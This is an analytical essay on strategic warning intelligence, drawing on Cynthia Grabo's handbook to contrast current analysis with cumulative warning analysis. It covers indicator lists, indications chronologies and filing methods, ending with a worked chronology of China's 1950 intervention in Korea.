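# Current Intelligence and Cumulative Analysis in Strategic Warning

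## What current analysts and warning analysts do

Strategic warning is the branch of intelligence work that deals with surprise attack. A government facing a hostile state wants to know whether that state is preparing to use force, in time to respond. Current analysts and warning analysts both have a claim to this work, and they read much of the same material. Current analysts follow events as they happen and report them to officials, usually every day. Warning analysts focus on the narrower question of whether an adversary is preparing a hostile action, and they review weeks or months of material to answer it.

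Warning analysis is a fairly young specialism. Cynthia Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, traced it to the first years of the Cold War. Pearl Harbor had shown that a war could begin without a declaration or other conventional notice, and long-range weapons then made a surprise attack more dangerous. Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government for some thirty years, repeats a story about President Truman without vouching for it. In the story, Truman received many conflicting reports at the start of the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and asked who was keeping track of all these indications.

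By early 1949 at least two small groups were trying to provide strategic warning, one in Army Intelligence and one under CIA auspices. By the spring of 1950 both were gravely worried by the number of signs that the Communist states were preparing to attack somewhere. Their reports were informal, went to few readers and probably never reached a policy maker. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Within weeks representatives of the armed services were meeting weekly to review the signs together, and the civilian agencies soon joined them. In January 1951 the meeting officially became the Watch Committee, which lasted until 1975.

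### Four kinds of intelligence work

The usual way of dividing up intelligence comes from Sherman Kent, an analyst in America's wartime intelligence service and later in the CIA. Davis (1992), in *Analysis and Policy*, considered Kent's *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) probably the most influential book ever written on American intelligence analysis. Kent split knowledge of foreign countries into descriptive, reporting and evaluative elements, which roughly cover what is there, what is changing and what may come. *The Content of Intelligence*, a paper in the CIA's declassified files with the same chapter titles as Kent's book, illustrates the division with examples.

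Descriptive work yields basic intelligence, the standing reference knowledge of a country's forces, organisation, doctrine and practices. It can be very detailed. The paper's list for a port includes the depth of water at low tide, the cranes, the warehouses, the repair yards and the state of local labour. In another of its examples, an American officer in the Second World War had to land fighter aircraft at Algiers and get them to a nearby airfield. He had excellent data on the harbour, but nobody had told him how wide the streets were, so he took the wings off, although at least one route turned out to be wide enough to leave them on.

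The main American product of this kind was the National Intelligence Survey, a series of reference works on foreign countries. In *What Basic Intelligence Seeks To Do*, Martin pictured its reader as a briefing officer who is not quite sure where a country is and has an hour to explain an attempted coup there to his general. Such a work has to stay usable for years, so it cannot keep up with the news. Martin gave the example of a survey of Cuba finished in late 1958, just before Castro took power. Its basic judgments would have been badly out of date by mid-1960.

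Current intelligence analysts keep up with events. Their best-known American product is the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary that the agencies prepare for the president. *The Content of Intelligence* lists what a reporting staff might have to watch, from new warships and changes in conscription to the contents of elementary history textbooks, but acknowledges that no staff could watch it all. It recommends following whatever bears on national problems that have already come up or seem to be on the way. This is sensible, but it ties current reporting rather closely to what officials are already worried about.

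Kent's evaluative element became the estimate, a formal judgment of how a situation is likely to develop, usually agreed between the agencies. The paper uses an invented country, Great Frusina, to show the reasoning. The analyst first specifies the adversary, time and place, because a country's strength in general cannot be calculated. He then asks what influence Great Frusina could exert in that dispute and what weaknesses would limit it. After that, he asks what it will probably do, on its own initiative or in response to others. The finished product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the Kent School, where CIA analysts train, calls the intelligence community's "Cadillac" product. Kent ran the office that wrote these estimates for more than fifteen years.

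Warning intelligence has no category of its own in this scheme. It concerns the future, as estimates do, but it must also take in the newest reports, and analysts need good reference knowledge to tell an abnormal troop movement from an ordinary one. Grabo described it as closely allied with the other three types of intelligence but "somewhat separate". An editor's note in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) distinguishes warning by its purpose, so a warning is still a warning when it reaches officials in a daily bulletin or an estimate.

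The Watch Committee issued a weekly report devoted solely to warning, numbered in series from August 1950. The Army first provided the research support, and a full-time staff, the National Indications Center, took over in 1954. Each report gave a judgment on whether there was a threat of new military action and usually included a discussion of the evidence. In a quiet week, it might be brief and conclude that there was no such threat. Grabo thought even these reports were worth having because they gave some assurance that someone had checked for a threat.

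Grabo also defined "warning intelligence" narrowly, generally restricting it to military action by hostile Communist states and to other serious developments that might draw those states in. A coup in Bolivia or the kidnapping of a diplomat in Guatemala matters to Washington, and intelligence should try to foresee it, but current analysts and the round-the-clock watch offices handle such events daily. If warning analysts took them on as well, they would duplicate the work and could lose sight of their main task. Fifteen years later, in *Warning Intelligence*, a monograph for the public, she acknowledged newer problems such as terrorism and the drug trade. She thought specialists could handle most of these, and kept her narrow definition.

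### Indicators and indications

Warning analysts distinguish indicators from indications. An indicator is a step an adversary is expected to take, or might take, before acting. Analysts usually list indicators beforehand so they can watch for them. An indication is information suggesting that such a step, or anything else that bears on the adversary's likely course, has happened. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that one military district called up its reservists last Tuesday is an indication. Grabo acknowledged that many people in the field used "indicator" for both.

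Almost anything can serve as an indication: a photograph, a propaganda broadcast, a diplomatic note, an agent's report, or the absence of something expected. Indications can be positive, negative or ambiguous. Grabo gives the example of the border between the Soviet Union and China, which had been close to war in 1969. A continuing build-up of Soviet troops there is a positive indication, since it suggests preparation for a possible conflict. If there is no sign that Moscow is also mobilising, or requisitioning transport on an extraordinary scale, she considers that probably a negative indication. A Soviet offer to negotiate at the same time is ambiguous, because it may be a real attempt to avoid war, a deception, or a way of gaining time.

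All three can be true in the same week, and they do not simply cancel out. The missing mobilisation is evidence against an attack in the next few days, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the troops are there for a purpose.

Analysts are supposed to distinguish doubt about what an event means from doubt about whether the report of it is true. If the event is certain but its meaning is not, they should write that it "may indicate" something. If the report itself is doubtful, they should write "if true, this indicates". Several doubts can also apply at once. When a government issues new cards to its reservists, for example, it may be about to call them up, and the call-up may be the start of a partial mobilisation or just routine refresher training. The cards may also reflect only a change in paperwork. Grabo called such evidence "indications of indications", and much of a warning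 analyst's raw material is of this kind.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Tactical warning comes when an attack has begun, or is so close that the forces are moving or nobody can call them back. It typically comes from a radar station or a commander at the front, and it leaves officials almost nothing to deliberate about. The US Joint Chiefs' dictionary, as Grabo quoted it, defined it as a notification that the enemy has initiated hostilities, received any time between the launch of the attack and its arrival.

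Strategic warning is a judgment that hostile action is probable, given early enough for considered decisions. It need not say when the action will come. Grabo stressed this because the Joint Chiefs' dictionary defined strategic warning as a notification that hostilities "may be imminent", which could arrive days or only minutes ahead. She thought this definition unrealistic, because a government that already had evidence of preparations would hardly put off every decision until the attack looked imminent. By her definition, an analyst who sees an army massing in spring and concludes that its government has probably decided to use force has given strategic warning, even if the attack comes in August and the analyst did not predict the month.

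The line between strategic and tactical warning is not sharp. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia late on 20 August 1968, and Grabo asked, without answering, whether a warning issued early that afternoon would have been strategic or tactical. She judged a warning by whether it left officials time to think and commanders time to prepare. By that test, a service that warns only minutes ahead has failed, whatever the warning is called. In *Warning Intelligence* she added that the warning must also reach the decision-maker and convince him.

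Even professional analysts used timing terms loosely. "Imminent" meant anything from now to a few days ahead. "Immediate future" meant about a week, and in a weekly report it often meant only the time until the next report. "Near future" could mean anything from a week to several months, and for years the standard negative conclusion was that the Soviet Union would not start hostilities in the near future. Grabo acknowledged that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because analysts wanted to leave some doubt about how far ahead they could see.

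### Grabo and her handbook

Grabo was a Chicagoan with two degrees from the University of Chicago. Army Intelligence recruited her soon after Pearl Harbor, and she began in 1942 as an analyst on Latin America, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) Alumni Association's *DIA Torch Bearers Awards*. In 1949 she moved to the Soviet branch to work on Communist military threats. She was a researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, then served on the smaller Strategic Warning Staff that succeeded it. She retired in December 1979 according to her 1987 monograph, or in 1980 according to other accounts.

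She wrote the handbook unofficially, in her own time. She wrote it because real warning crises are rare. Only a dozen or so since 1950 deserved study, by her count, from Korea to Cuba, and few analysts had worked through more than two or three. An analyst might face his first crisis with no experience of one, and she hoped a written record could make up for some of what he lacked.

Grabo also thought the method had a better record than its reputation suggested. The handbook opens with a meeting where someone said that indications analysts had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention in Korea later in 1950. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, because "no one believed you". The claim of success needs some qualification, because by Grabo's own account the warnings of spring 1950 were of aggression "in one or more areas", which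 is much less specific than a forecast of an invasion of South Korea. In 1987 she also wrote that the attack had caught the agencies largely by surprise.

The Defense Intelligence Agency printed the first volume, with eighteen of a planned forty chapters, as a secret document in the summer of 1972. Two more classified volumes followed, in the autumn of that year and in 1974. In December 2002 the Joint Military Intelligence College, a Pentagon school, published *Anticipating Surprise*, a short book that Jan Goldman had edited down from the three volumes. A fuller edition came out in 2010 without the last ten chapters, which the government kept classified. Those chapters appeared in Grabo and Goldman's *Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (2015), the first complete edition. If the numbering of 1972 held, most of them concern how to reach a warning judgment and report it.

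By the time Grabo retired, American intelligence had alert centres staffed day and night, fast communications between them, and analysts whose only job was to keep up with the latest reports. She granted that this helped the agencies share information and respond quickly, but denied that it was enough. If she was right, we need to explain why a service whose analysts read every new report, and read it well, can still be surprised by an attack.

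## Where Grabo draws the line between current and warning analysis

In the third chapter of her handbook, "What Warning Is, and Is Not", Grabo argued that warning is not a natural by-product of current analysis. She expected this to surprise people, because current analysts follow every new development and a government under threat seems to need the latest information, so they seem best placed to warn it. She agreed that analysts cannot warn without new information, but she thought that even diligent reading of it does not usually produce the best warning.

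### Old reports and late reports

In Grabo's view, the best warning analysis needs a detailed and continuing review of all the information, going back weeks and months, that may bear on the present situation. This report calls that review "cumulative analysis", though the term is not hers. Warning analysis also needs a sound understanding of the adversary's objectives, doctrine, practices and organisation, which comes from basic intelligence. The analyst keeps going back to old reports, not just when someone asks about them, because new reports can change what the old ones mean.

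Grabo thought the latest report was often not the most useful. When it was, this might be only because it connected with something from weeks before, or confirmed an uncertain but vital fragment the analyst had held for months.

In a hypothetical case, a source of doubtful reliability reports in March that an army has asked the railways to set aside flatcars for the summer. Nobody would put this in a daily bulletin. In June, an attaché sees rows of empty flatcars near a garrison, which is also of little interest by itself. Together, the two reports suggest that the source was right and that the army had been planning a large movement for at least three months. An analyst who had thrown away the March report would miss this connection.

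Grabo wrote that once a threat is clear, analysts can often trace the preparations back for months. Reports that had looked unreliable or even ridiculous become relevant, provided the analyst has saved them. Saving them matters because a current analyst has to judge a report on the day it arrives, but its value for warning may depend on later reports.

Grabo argued that reports received months late are still indications for warning analysis. If an agency learns in September about something that happened in May, a current intelligence editor could reasonably drop the report as out of date, but it may show that the adversary's preparations have gone much further than the warning analyst had believed.

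Her chapter on indicator lists contains a fact of this sort, although she used it to make a different point. A defector from one of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 said that his regiment had received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May, more than three months earlier, but then had to return it. Grabo did not say when his account reached Western intelligence. An analyst who heard it in July would have learned that the regiment had already been nearly ready for combat. The analyst would also have needed to know that the regiment had returned the ammunition, because an old report can show how far preparations had gone by a certain date but not that they continued.

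### What daily reports leave out

A current analyst's main job is to write good current items, so he has to leave out many indications. According to Grabo, some are too tenuous individually, contradict each other, or are not recent. There may be too many to report, or they may not make a good story. Others, sometimes the most important, are too secret for the usual publications, as when the agencies could not mention the Soviet missiles in Cuba for a week in October 1962.

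Some of these reasons would apply to any publication. A warning report with the same readers would be subject to the same secrecy rules, and no publication has room for everything. The other reasons have more to do with the daily format. An editor asks whether each item is solid, whether it is new and whether it makes a story. An item can fail all three tests and still be one of thirty that together make an attack look likely, so the editor may make a sensible decision about each item and still leave out important evidence.

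Leaving items unpublished would matter less if the same analysts kept and reread them later, but Grabo doubted that current analysts had the time. She pointed to the night duty officer, who may be the most up-to-date person in the building but has probably never seen many of the items from the preceding months.

The omissions also affect later attempts to reconstruct a crisis. Investigators often start with the current publications. Grabo thought this was fine up to a point, but warned them not to expect the whole story there, or even the real one. The agencies may have had a sign that the daily bulletins left out.

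### The lull before an attack

In many cases the signs of an attack thin out before it comes, and there may even seem to be a lull in the preparations. Grabo's handbook records an expression for this, that "warning ran out for us" ten days or two weeks before the attack. In *Strategic Warning*, an article on the problem of timing, she quoted an American national estimate from 1966 that took the more intuitive view that evidence grows and improves as an attack gets closer, with the clearest warning coming last. It concluded that intelligence was unlikely to give warning of a probable Soviet intent to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all. Grabo thought that neither the history of warfare nor the experience of warning analysts supported this view.

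Her main explanation is that the most visible preparations come early. Moving large forces and their supplies takes weeks or months, and an army can almost never hide this entirely. Once the buildup is nearly complete, the adversary can attack more or less when he chooses. The remaining steps are mostly staff conferences, inspections, issuing ammunition and giving final orders, and outsiders can see little of them. Even the last move to the starting positions may happen at night, with tight control of communications. A well-placed agent or a defector might give warning in time, but a government cannot count on having one.

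Attacks are also often late. Grabo cited a study of 162 cases with a planned date of attack, in which about 44 per cent were delayed, 5 per cent went early and 51 per cent kept to schedule. The most common causes of delay were weather and administrative problems. Bad weather alone forced the Germans to postpone their Verdun offensive of 1916 nine times. A government may also keep its army waiting for weeks after it is ready, hoping the threat alone will make its opponent give in. There may be very little new to observe during such a delay, but not every delay is quiet. In the month before the Chinese offensive in Korea in late November 1950, analysts received many hard signs of preparation but almost nothing on its timing.

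The Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria in August 1945 shows that analysts can give strategic warning without last-minute signs. According to Grabo, the Japanese watched the Soviet build-up for about seven months and correctly judged that an attack was coming. By July, they had also concluded that Soviet forces would be ready at any time after 1 August. The Japanese army in Manchuria therefore had strategic warning, but it had no immediate, tactical warning before the attack came around midnight on 8–9 August.

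A daily report can mislead in this period even if every sentence in it is true, because it reports changes. Suppose an army moves ten divisions to a border in June and none in July. The bulletin will carry a series of alarming items in June and almost nothing in July, though all ten divisions are still there and still dangerous. Grabo warned that readers may get the impression that the threat has eased, and that the analyst writing the bulletin may come to believe this too.

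A lull alone is not a sign of attack, because alarming news also stops when an adversary calls off his plans. To tell the difference, the analyst has to find out whether the ten divisions have gone home, which requires a record of what arrived. Grabo's evidence on how often lulls occur is also rather thin, because she wrote from experience and the study of 162 cases measured delays, not the number of signs that analysts received. The evidence is enough to show that officials should not find a quiet bulletin reassuring, but not to establish how often a lull comes before a war.

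*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, complains that people throughout the Department of Defense still expect intelligence to supply clear, infallible details of when and how a war will begin, an expectation Grabo also criticised.

### What Grabo conceded

Grabo wrote that warning analysts could not afford to fall behind on incoming reports, and that delays of even a few hours had contributed to serious failures. They therefore have to read much of what current analysts read, as well as the older material.

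She also accepted that some crises give analysts little evidence to accumulate. Her example was the Hungarian revolt of 1956, which broke out very suddenly. The Soviet army took only a few days to prepare to suppress it, and sent in units so hastily that analysts could not keep count of them. In such cases, she wrote, warning analysis and current analysis are more or less the same thing. She thought these cases were rare, and maintained in her 1987 monograph that very few crises arrive without hints well beforehand. That is probably easier to say in hindsight, when analysts know which hints to look for.

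In the handbook's chapter on organisation, Grabo conceded that on most days the warning effort and the current effort "are not very different", and the warning analyst has little new to do. Most current problems, including many "hot crises", do not lead to war. Separate warning analysis may be unnecessary much of the time, but she thought it was desperately needed when an adversary was secretly preparing to attack.

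In an ordinary week, then, a current analyst's work might not look much different from a warning analyst's. The difference matters in the months before a few major crises, and nobody can be sure at the time which months those are. Agencies often set up special task forces when a crisis becomes obvious, but Grabo thought they usually did so too late for detailed early warning. A team that starts work at that point has to find and read the earlier material while also dealing with the crisis.

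Patton's account of the American system as it was taking shape, *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, seems to put the overlap in the opposite place, saying that the warning process tends to merge with current and estimative work when a threat appears great. The two accounts may describe different stages. Patton had in mind a crisis that top officials had already recognised, when the Watch Committee could meet and get a conclusion to the White House in less than an hour. Grabo was more worried about the build-up, before officials had agreed that there was a crisis. Current and warning work could easily be similar in quiet times, diverge during a build-up, and converge again once everyone can see the threat.

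By 1987 Grabo had softened her wording, saying that the mistake was to regard warning "solely" as a current intelligence problem. She also acknowledged that current publications and briefings normally give officials most of the relevant information, especially as a crisis develops. Her case for cumulative analysis still holds, because it concerns how analysts reach a warning judgment, which they can then deliver in a daily bulletin.

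### Other ways of drawing the line

American agencies have never settled on a definition of warning. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, found surprisingly little consensus on how to define and describe it, and no underlying theory of practice. So it makes sense that people who worked closely with Grabo, or on her text, drew the line between current and warning analysis differently.

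In *A Watchman for All Seasons*, Euan Davis described the warning analyst as a current analyst "under instruction" to review the same intelligence from a different perspective. Current analysts try to work out what the adversary intends in the short run, while the warning analyst tests more extreme hypotheses, including the worst case. Davis (not the Davis who wrote *Analysis and Policy*) was director of the National Indications Center in the early 1970s, when Grabo was on its staff. The two prepared a presentation on deception, which Davis gave in April 1972 at a seminar sponsored by the Joint Chiefs.

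Davis borrowed Kent's invented country, Great Frusina, to show the difference between current and warning analysis. Great Frusina threatens its small neighbour, Outer Riding, which has a defence pact with the United States. The political analyst sees the threat as an attempt to win over dissatisfied groups at home. The economic analyst works out how long it would take to prepare an intervention, and the military analyst counts the units exercising near the border. The warning analyst asks whether the dispute might be cover for a surprise attack on the United States. He checks where Great Frusina's submarines and heavy bombers are, and whether anyone is moving art treasures out of the capital. Outer Riding has no bombers or missiles that could reach the capital, so if the art is being moved, the government may be expecting retaliation from another country.

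On this account, current and warning analysis differ in the question the analyst is trying to answer, not in the age of the evidence. But the question and the age of the evidence are hard to separate in practice. Davis also wrote that the warning analyst frequently goes back to small items that have long since lost their value as current intelligence, and that he needs yardsticks for normal behaviour. Ten submarines outside their usual area mean little to someone who does not know how many were there last year. Grabo's analyst also needs some idea of what an attack would require, because an analyst with a large file and no hypothesis would have trouble deciding what to keep.

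Davis and Grabo differ more over what the analyst should conclude. Davis wanted warning analysis to sound more ominous than current analysis, because he saw the warning analyst as by definition the advocate of the worst possible case. Grabo called warning an assessment of probabilities and wanted it to be as realistic as possible. Davis also asked for realistic judgments and warned against continually crying wolf, but this conflicts with his demand for advocacy, since officials will probably discount an analyst they know always argues for the worst case. Grabo's version seems safer because it lets an analyst test the worst case without having to argue for it.

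They also suggest different remedies. If the difference lies in the question the analyst asks, a manager can tell a good current analyst to ask a different one. Patton came close to this view when he said warning work was first of all about cultivating a "mental attitude". He thought warning officers did not need deep knowledge of any region or subject, because they could rely on experts. On Grabo's account, the analyst would also need the older reports and the time to reread them.

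The editor's note in *Anticipating Surprise*, which defines warning by its purpose, is easier to reconcile with Grabo's views, because she had suggested that warning analysts should get the chance to publish in the regular current and basic publications. The 2002 edition also softened her 1972 heading, "Warning is not current intelligence", to "Warning Intelligence Is Not the Same As Current Intelligence".

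The note could do some harm if a manager took it to mean that the daily staff will produce warning while doing their other work. In the preface to Grabo's book, Goldman cautions agencies against treating warning as only a by-product of other intelligence.

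## How a warning file is built: extracts, chronology and indicator lists

Analysts can reread old reports only if someone has kept them in a usable form. Grabo explained how to do this in the second part of her 1972 handbook, but she had no complete answer to what analysts had been asking her for years, which was what to keep and how to find it again. A major crisis could overwhelm an analyst with paper, much of it situation reports repeating raw data from 48 hours earlier. She thought nothing had yet replaced a retentive memory and a sense of how things fit together.

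She gave the analyst four filing tasks: extracting possible indications from incoming reports, compiling the highlights in a form that is quick to use, coping with sudden short crises, and keeping long-term files.

### Extracting the raw reports

Grabo's first rule was that the analyst must have the raw information. The analyst should copy it word for word, or summarise it competently if it is very long, and keep its source, its date and the evaluation that came with it. The analyst does not need the current intelligence summaries, or situation reports unless they contain new data.

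A warning file does not keep summaries, although they are shorter and already checked, because they can leave out reports that matter later. In the flatcar example, a summary of March's military news would probably have left out the doubtful report about the railways, and nobody could have recovered it from the summary in June.

Grabo recommended that duty officers select raw items around the clock for an informal daily publication. Analysts could ask for additions, then clip the items and mount them on five-by-eight-inch cards under subject headings. She preferred this to relying on a microfilm library because analysts who kept their own subject files did much of their research as they went along. With the library, they had to find each item separately and start from scratch. Microfilm was more useful for checking a specific point.

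The analyst files each item under the date the event occurred, rather than the date the report arrived, to see how events relate to each other in time. The two dates can be months apart. Order-of-battle analysts, who track enemy units and their locations, usually wanted positive evidence on each unit before they would "accept" that it had moved, and their summaries often omitted the date of the move. They took ten months to accept the first two North Vietnamese regiments to enter South Vietnam, which arrived in the winter of 1964–65, and they accepted several later arrivals at the same time. In a file arranged by date of acceptance, a build-up that had gone on for most of a year would look like a sudden influx.

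Grabo advised analysts to keep the headings flexible by writing them in pencil, leaving them unnumbered, and splitting or renaming them as events required. Each area needed its own section, so reports of Chinese troops moving towards the Soviet border should be kept apart from reports of Chinese troops in North Vietnam. The broad categories of an indicator list, such as mobilisation, made good headings. An analyst who instead made a heading for every item on the list would have many empty headings and many reports that fitted none of them. He might never in his career receive a timely report that a front-line company had been issued maps of the enemy territory opposite. If he did, he would recognise its importance without a heading, and he would probably not have time to file it before war began.

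### The indications chronology

Even a good card file leaves the analyst with a lot to read, and he can miss connections between items filed under different headings. Grabo's solution was the indications chronology, which she thought more useful than any other method yet devised. It is a brief list, in order of occurrence, of everything that might be a sign of aggressive action or other abnormal activity. It includes reported facts, alleged plans and rumours. The analyst notes which items are doubtful and, where it helps, where they came from. He does not have to prove that the items are related, but a connection must be possible, however remote.

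The chronology also includes significant actions by the analyst's own side and by other countries, since an adversary may be reacting to them. If an army goes on alert the day after its opponent announces an exercise, the alert may have an innocent explanation, which the analyst would miss if the file contained only the adversary's actions.

Reading the items in order can show that several preparations began at about the same time, which may help the analyst work out when the adversary made a decision. The analyst can also use the chronology to keep reports he did not understand when they came in. Grabo wrote that "while not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies." Critics objected that a chronology puts events together merely because they happened at the same time. She conceded this could be a valid complaint, but thought that in retrospect more of the information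 nearly always turned out to be relevant than most people had realised.

The chronology also has practical advantages. When reports are coming in quickly, the analyst can keep a separate page for each day and retype only the pages that change. He can edit the draft for distribution at short notice, or write an analysis from it. Once he has recorded an item, he can throw away much of the paper behind it. This conflicts slightly with the rule about keeping raw data, but Grabo seems to have meant the chronology to replace most of the paper after a crisis, when the analyst no longer needs to check the details every day.

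Few analysts prepared chronologies, and Grabo thought this was mainly because the work is slow and requires conscientious effort. For the third task, handling a sudden crisis, she advised the analyst to sort incoming material into a makeshift order, borrow clerks and basic intelligence analysts if possible, and let the files and even the chronology go if keeping them up would mean overlooking new information. She regretted that nobody could write a chronology when it would be most desirable.

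The fourth task is to keep files on old crises. Grabo thought these improved with age, whereas current intelligence files soon went out of date. For ten years hardly anyone asked for studies of the Soviet reaction to the Hungarian revolt of 1956, but interest revived in the summer of 1968 as the crisis in Czechoslovakia grew. Work on the Soviet reaction to the Suez crisis was suddenly in demand during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. She also wanted permanent files on how each country goes to war, covering its mobilisation laws, alert procedures, major exercises and civil defence plans.

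### Indicator lists

American and British intelligence agencies began compiling indicator lists in about 1948. The early lists treated the Communist world more or less as a single adversary. In the 1950s, analysts and field commands wrote many special lists for places such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait. From the late 1950s, the agencies tried to replace these with fewer, formally agreed lists. By 1972 they had separate lists for the Soviet Union and China.

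According to Grabo, the people who write an indicator list draw on three kinds of knowledge. They start with logic and long precedent, because any country that means to attack must supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and give the order. They then add what they know of the country's military doctrine and what it did in a recent war or crisis. She especially valued crises that had ended in fighting, because there was no doubt that the preparations were real. The agencies refined several items on their Soviet lists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. A list can have a dozen or more entries for the mobilisation of manpower alone.

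Grabo thought the most useful thing about indicator lists might be the work of writing them. Specialists who knew the details of an adversary's forces had to work with warning analysts who knew what kinds of things to look for, and both learned from it. She was much less sure of the finished list's value to an attaché abroad, because he could never observe many of the items and the rest would be too general. He also had a better sense of what was abnormal in his area than any list could give him.

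An experienced analyst at headquarters rarely needed to look at the indicator list. Davis's *Watchman for All Seasons* describes him as matching incoming scraps of information against it in his mind. When signs of trouble accumulated, Grabo thought he should take out the list and sort its items into those he had seen, those that had definitely not occurred, and those on which he had too little information to say. The last two groups are easy to confuse. If an analyst has no reports of the army requisitioning civilian trucks, the army may not have done so, or he may have nobody watching the trucks. He can ask someone in the field to find out.

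Even in a major crisis, an adversary may take only a fairly small fraction of the steps on a comprehensive list, and even the best collection system is likely to detect only some of those. Suppose, for illustration, that a list has 200 items, a real attack involves 60 of them, and analysts detect 15. On the eve of war they would have ticked only 7.5 per cent of the list, so a manager waiting for half the items to be ticked would never reach that threshold.

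Some preparations escape notice even where collection is good. Before East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin in August 1961, Western intelligence on East Berlin was better than on anywhere else in the Communist world, and Western patrols passed close to the preparations. Grabo, who often complained that people ignored indications, found few that they had ignored here. The evidence had suggested a less drastic closure, between Berlin and the surrounding East German territory.

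Crises also produce signs that nobody thought to list, and some are too vague to check off a list. In the second volume of the handbook, Grabo pointed out that political indicators are much less precise than military ones. "Protracted high-level leadership meetings" may precede a war, but leaders also hold long meetings about domestic unrest. A few weeks before the Berlin blockade of 1948, General Lucius Clay, the American commander there, cabled Washington that he had felt a subtle change in the Soviet attitude but had no data to support it. His feeling turned out to be fairly accurate, but it would be hard to write an indicator for it.

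Grabo wrote that ticking off items on a list had never produced warning and never would. An unnamed colleague whom she quoted at length suggests why. Analysts can count a troop movement as a preparation for attack only if they already accept that the adversary might attack. If they think an attack is inconceivable, they will explain each movement in some other way and leave the item unchecked. The list can remind them to look for the movement, but they still have to judge its purpose.

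### Why the lists lost their time phases

By 1972 most indicator lists no longer divided their items into long-range, intermediate-range and short-range preparations. Analysts had once favored this division because it seemed reasonable to expect a country to build roads years before an attack and issue ammunition just before it, but experience had shown that the division could be misleading or even dangerous.

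Grabo gave several reasons why analysts stopped building timing into the indicator list and instead considered it when they interpreted the evidence. A new road may be part of a contingency plan, or an army may intend to use it as soon as it is finished. A step that looks short-term can come months early, as when some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May. In a sudden crisis like Hungary, all the preparations may take only days. Late reports can also make an old action look new.

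They also removed some preparations that took so long that they were doubtful indicators. Grabo's example was the start of a programme to build large numbers of submarines, which has at best a questionable connection with a future war.

This seems a sensible choice for detecting an attack, but it makes the method less able to catch gradual trends. Grabo's lists were for detecting that a country had begun to prepare for hostilities, usually over weeks or months. A navy that adds a few submarines each year may be far more dangerous after ten years, even though no single year's additions show that its government has decided to fight. Grabo recommended broad file headings partly to let analysts keep information on general trends, so the submarines could stay in the file as background. But analysts would have less reason to raise them as a warning if they weren't on the indicator list.

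### What computers could do

Grabo claimed no expertise in computers and discussed them only as an analyst. She thought they worked best on problems with exact answers or on events that happened often enough to show what was normal. Warning crises are rare, and analysts have to judge human behaviour from incomplete information that they often cannot verify. She also worried that, because analysts can select indications to support completely different opinions, a fairly junior person deciding what to enter could in theory influence the outcome more than the policy maker. She suspected that a machine weighing the quantity of evidence would be easier to deceive than a sceptical analyst, because a good deception supplies plenty of plausible evidence.

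Grabo was more hopeful about using computers to look things up. During the Cuban missile crisis, a report came in that some Soviet units were at "combat readiness number one". The people making American warning judgments could not find out through the usual channels whether this was the highest or the lowest level. They could have learned the answer from captured or stolen Soviet documents, but nobody found it until the crisis was over. Grabo wanted a computer to hold what she called the language of war, including the adversary's terms for alerts and mobilisation, the wartime names of headquarters, and the locations of reserve command posts. Experts would have to review it regularly. She also foresaw uses for computers in tactical warning, where sensors produce measurable data that people must compare almost instantly.

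Grabo's 2002 abridgement has no chapter on computers. Modern search tools have presumably made information much easier to look up than it was in 1972, at least in documents the analyst is cleared to see. Selecting and entering the data would still take time, which analysts rarely have in a crisis.

### A worked example: China enters the Korean War

Grabo thought the few surviving files on the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950 were among the most valuable in intelligence. Most analysts had destroyed theirs, and reconstructing the story from the raw reports would have been almost impossible. Historians have since recovered enough of it to show how a chronology works.

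In September 1950, United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur routed the North Korean army. In October they crossed the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas, and advanced towards the Yalu River and the Chinese border. The table follows Grabo's rule and lists events in the order they occurred. Several dates come from intercepted Chinese messages described in Vanderpool's *COMINT and the PRC Intervention in the Korean War*, a declassified history from the American codebreaking agency. Others come from a 1955 study by the CIA's historical staff. The figure for the Chinese crossing comes from Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*.

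| Event | When it happened | When it became known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the Chinese 42nd Army reaches Tonghua, within fifty miles of Korea | By 28 September | In the first three weeks of October, from intercepts | Vanderpool |
| Zhou Enlai, China's premier, warns the Indian ambassador that China will intervene if US forces cross the parallel | 3 October | By 12 October, when a CIA estimate discounted his threats | Grabo; Vanderpool; CIA |
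| UN forces cross the 38th parallel | 7 October | At once | CIA |
| Chinese troops cross into Korea | 260,000 by 19 October | After the first fighting; on 1 November the CIA told the president there were 15,000–20,000 | Brookings; CIA |
| Twenty troop trains head from Shanghai towards Manchuria | By 21 October | 21 October, from intercepts | Vanderpool |
| The 40th Army moves to Dandong, on the border | By 23 October | Codebreakers report it as possible on 23 October; other agencies list the move in early November | Vanderpool |
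| First Chinese attack | 25 or 26 October | At once, at the front | Vanderpool; Grabo |
| Pause before the main offensive | About a month | Many signs of preparation, almost none of the date | Grabo |
| Main Chinese offensive | 26 November | When it began | CIA |

Grabo's dates mostly agree with those in other accounts. Vanderpool also dates Zhou's warning to 3 October, although an intercepted message of 25 September, sent after a conversation with Zhou, had already reported that China would probably intervene if UN forces crossed the parallel. Grabo put the first contact with Chinese forces on 26 October, while Vanderpool says they attacked on the 25th. She may have used the date of a report instead of the date of the event, which would have broken her own rule, but this can't be determined from either account. She placed the main offensive a month after first contact, which fits the CIA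 study's date of two days after an estimate of 24 November.

The date of the crossing is less certain. Histories that draw on Chinese records usually date the start of the main crossing to the evening of 19 October, so the 260,000 may be the number of troops who crossed over the following days. Either way, the 1 November estimate was far too low, and it assumed that the parent units were still in Manchuria. It would have been useful here to follow Grabo's advice that warning analysts treat the troop strength they can prove as the minimum, because intelligence had usually underestimated deployments in a crisis.

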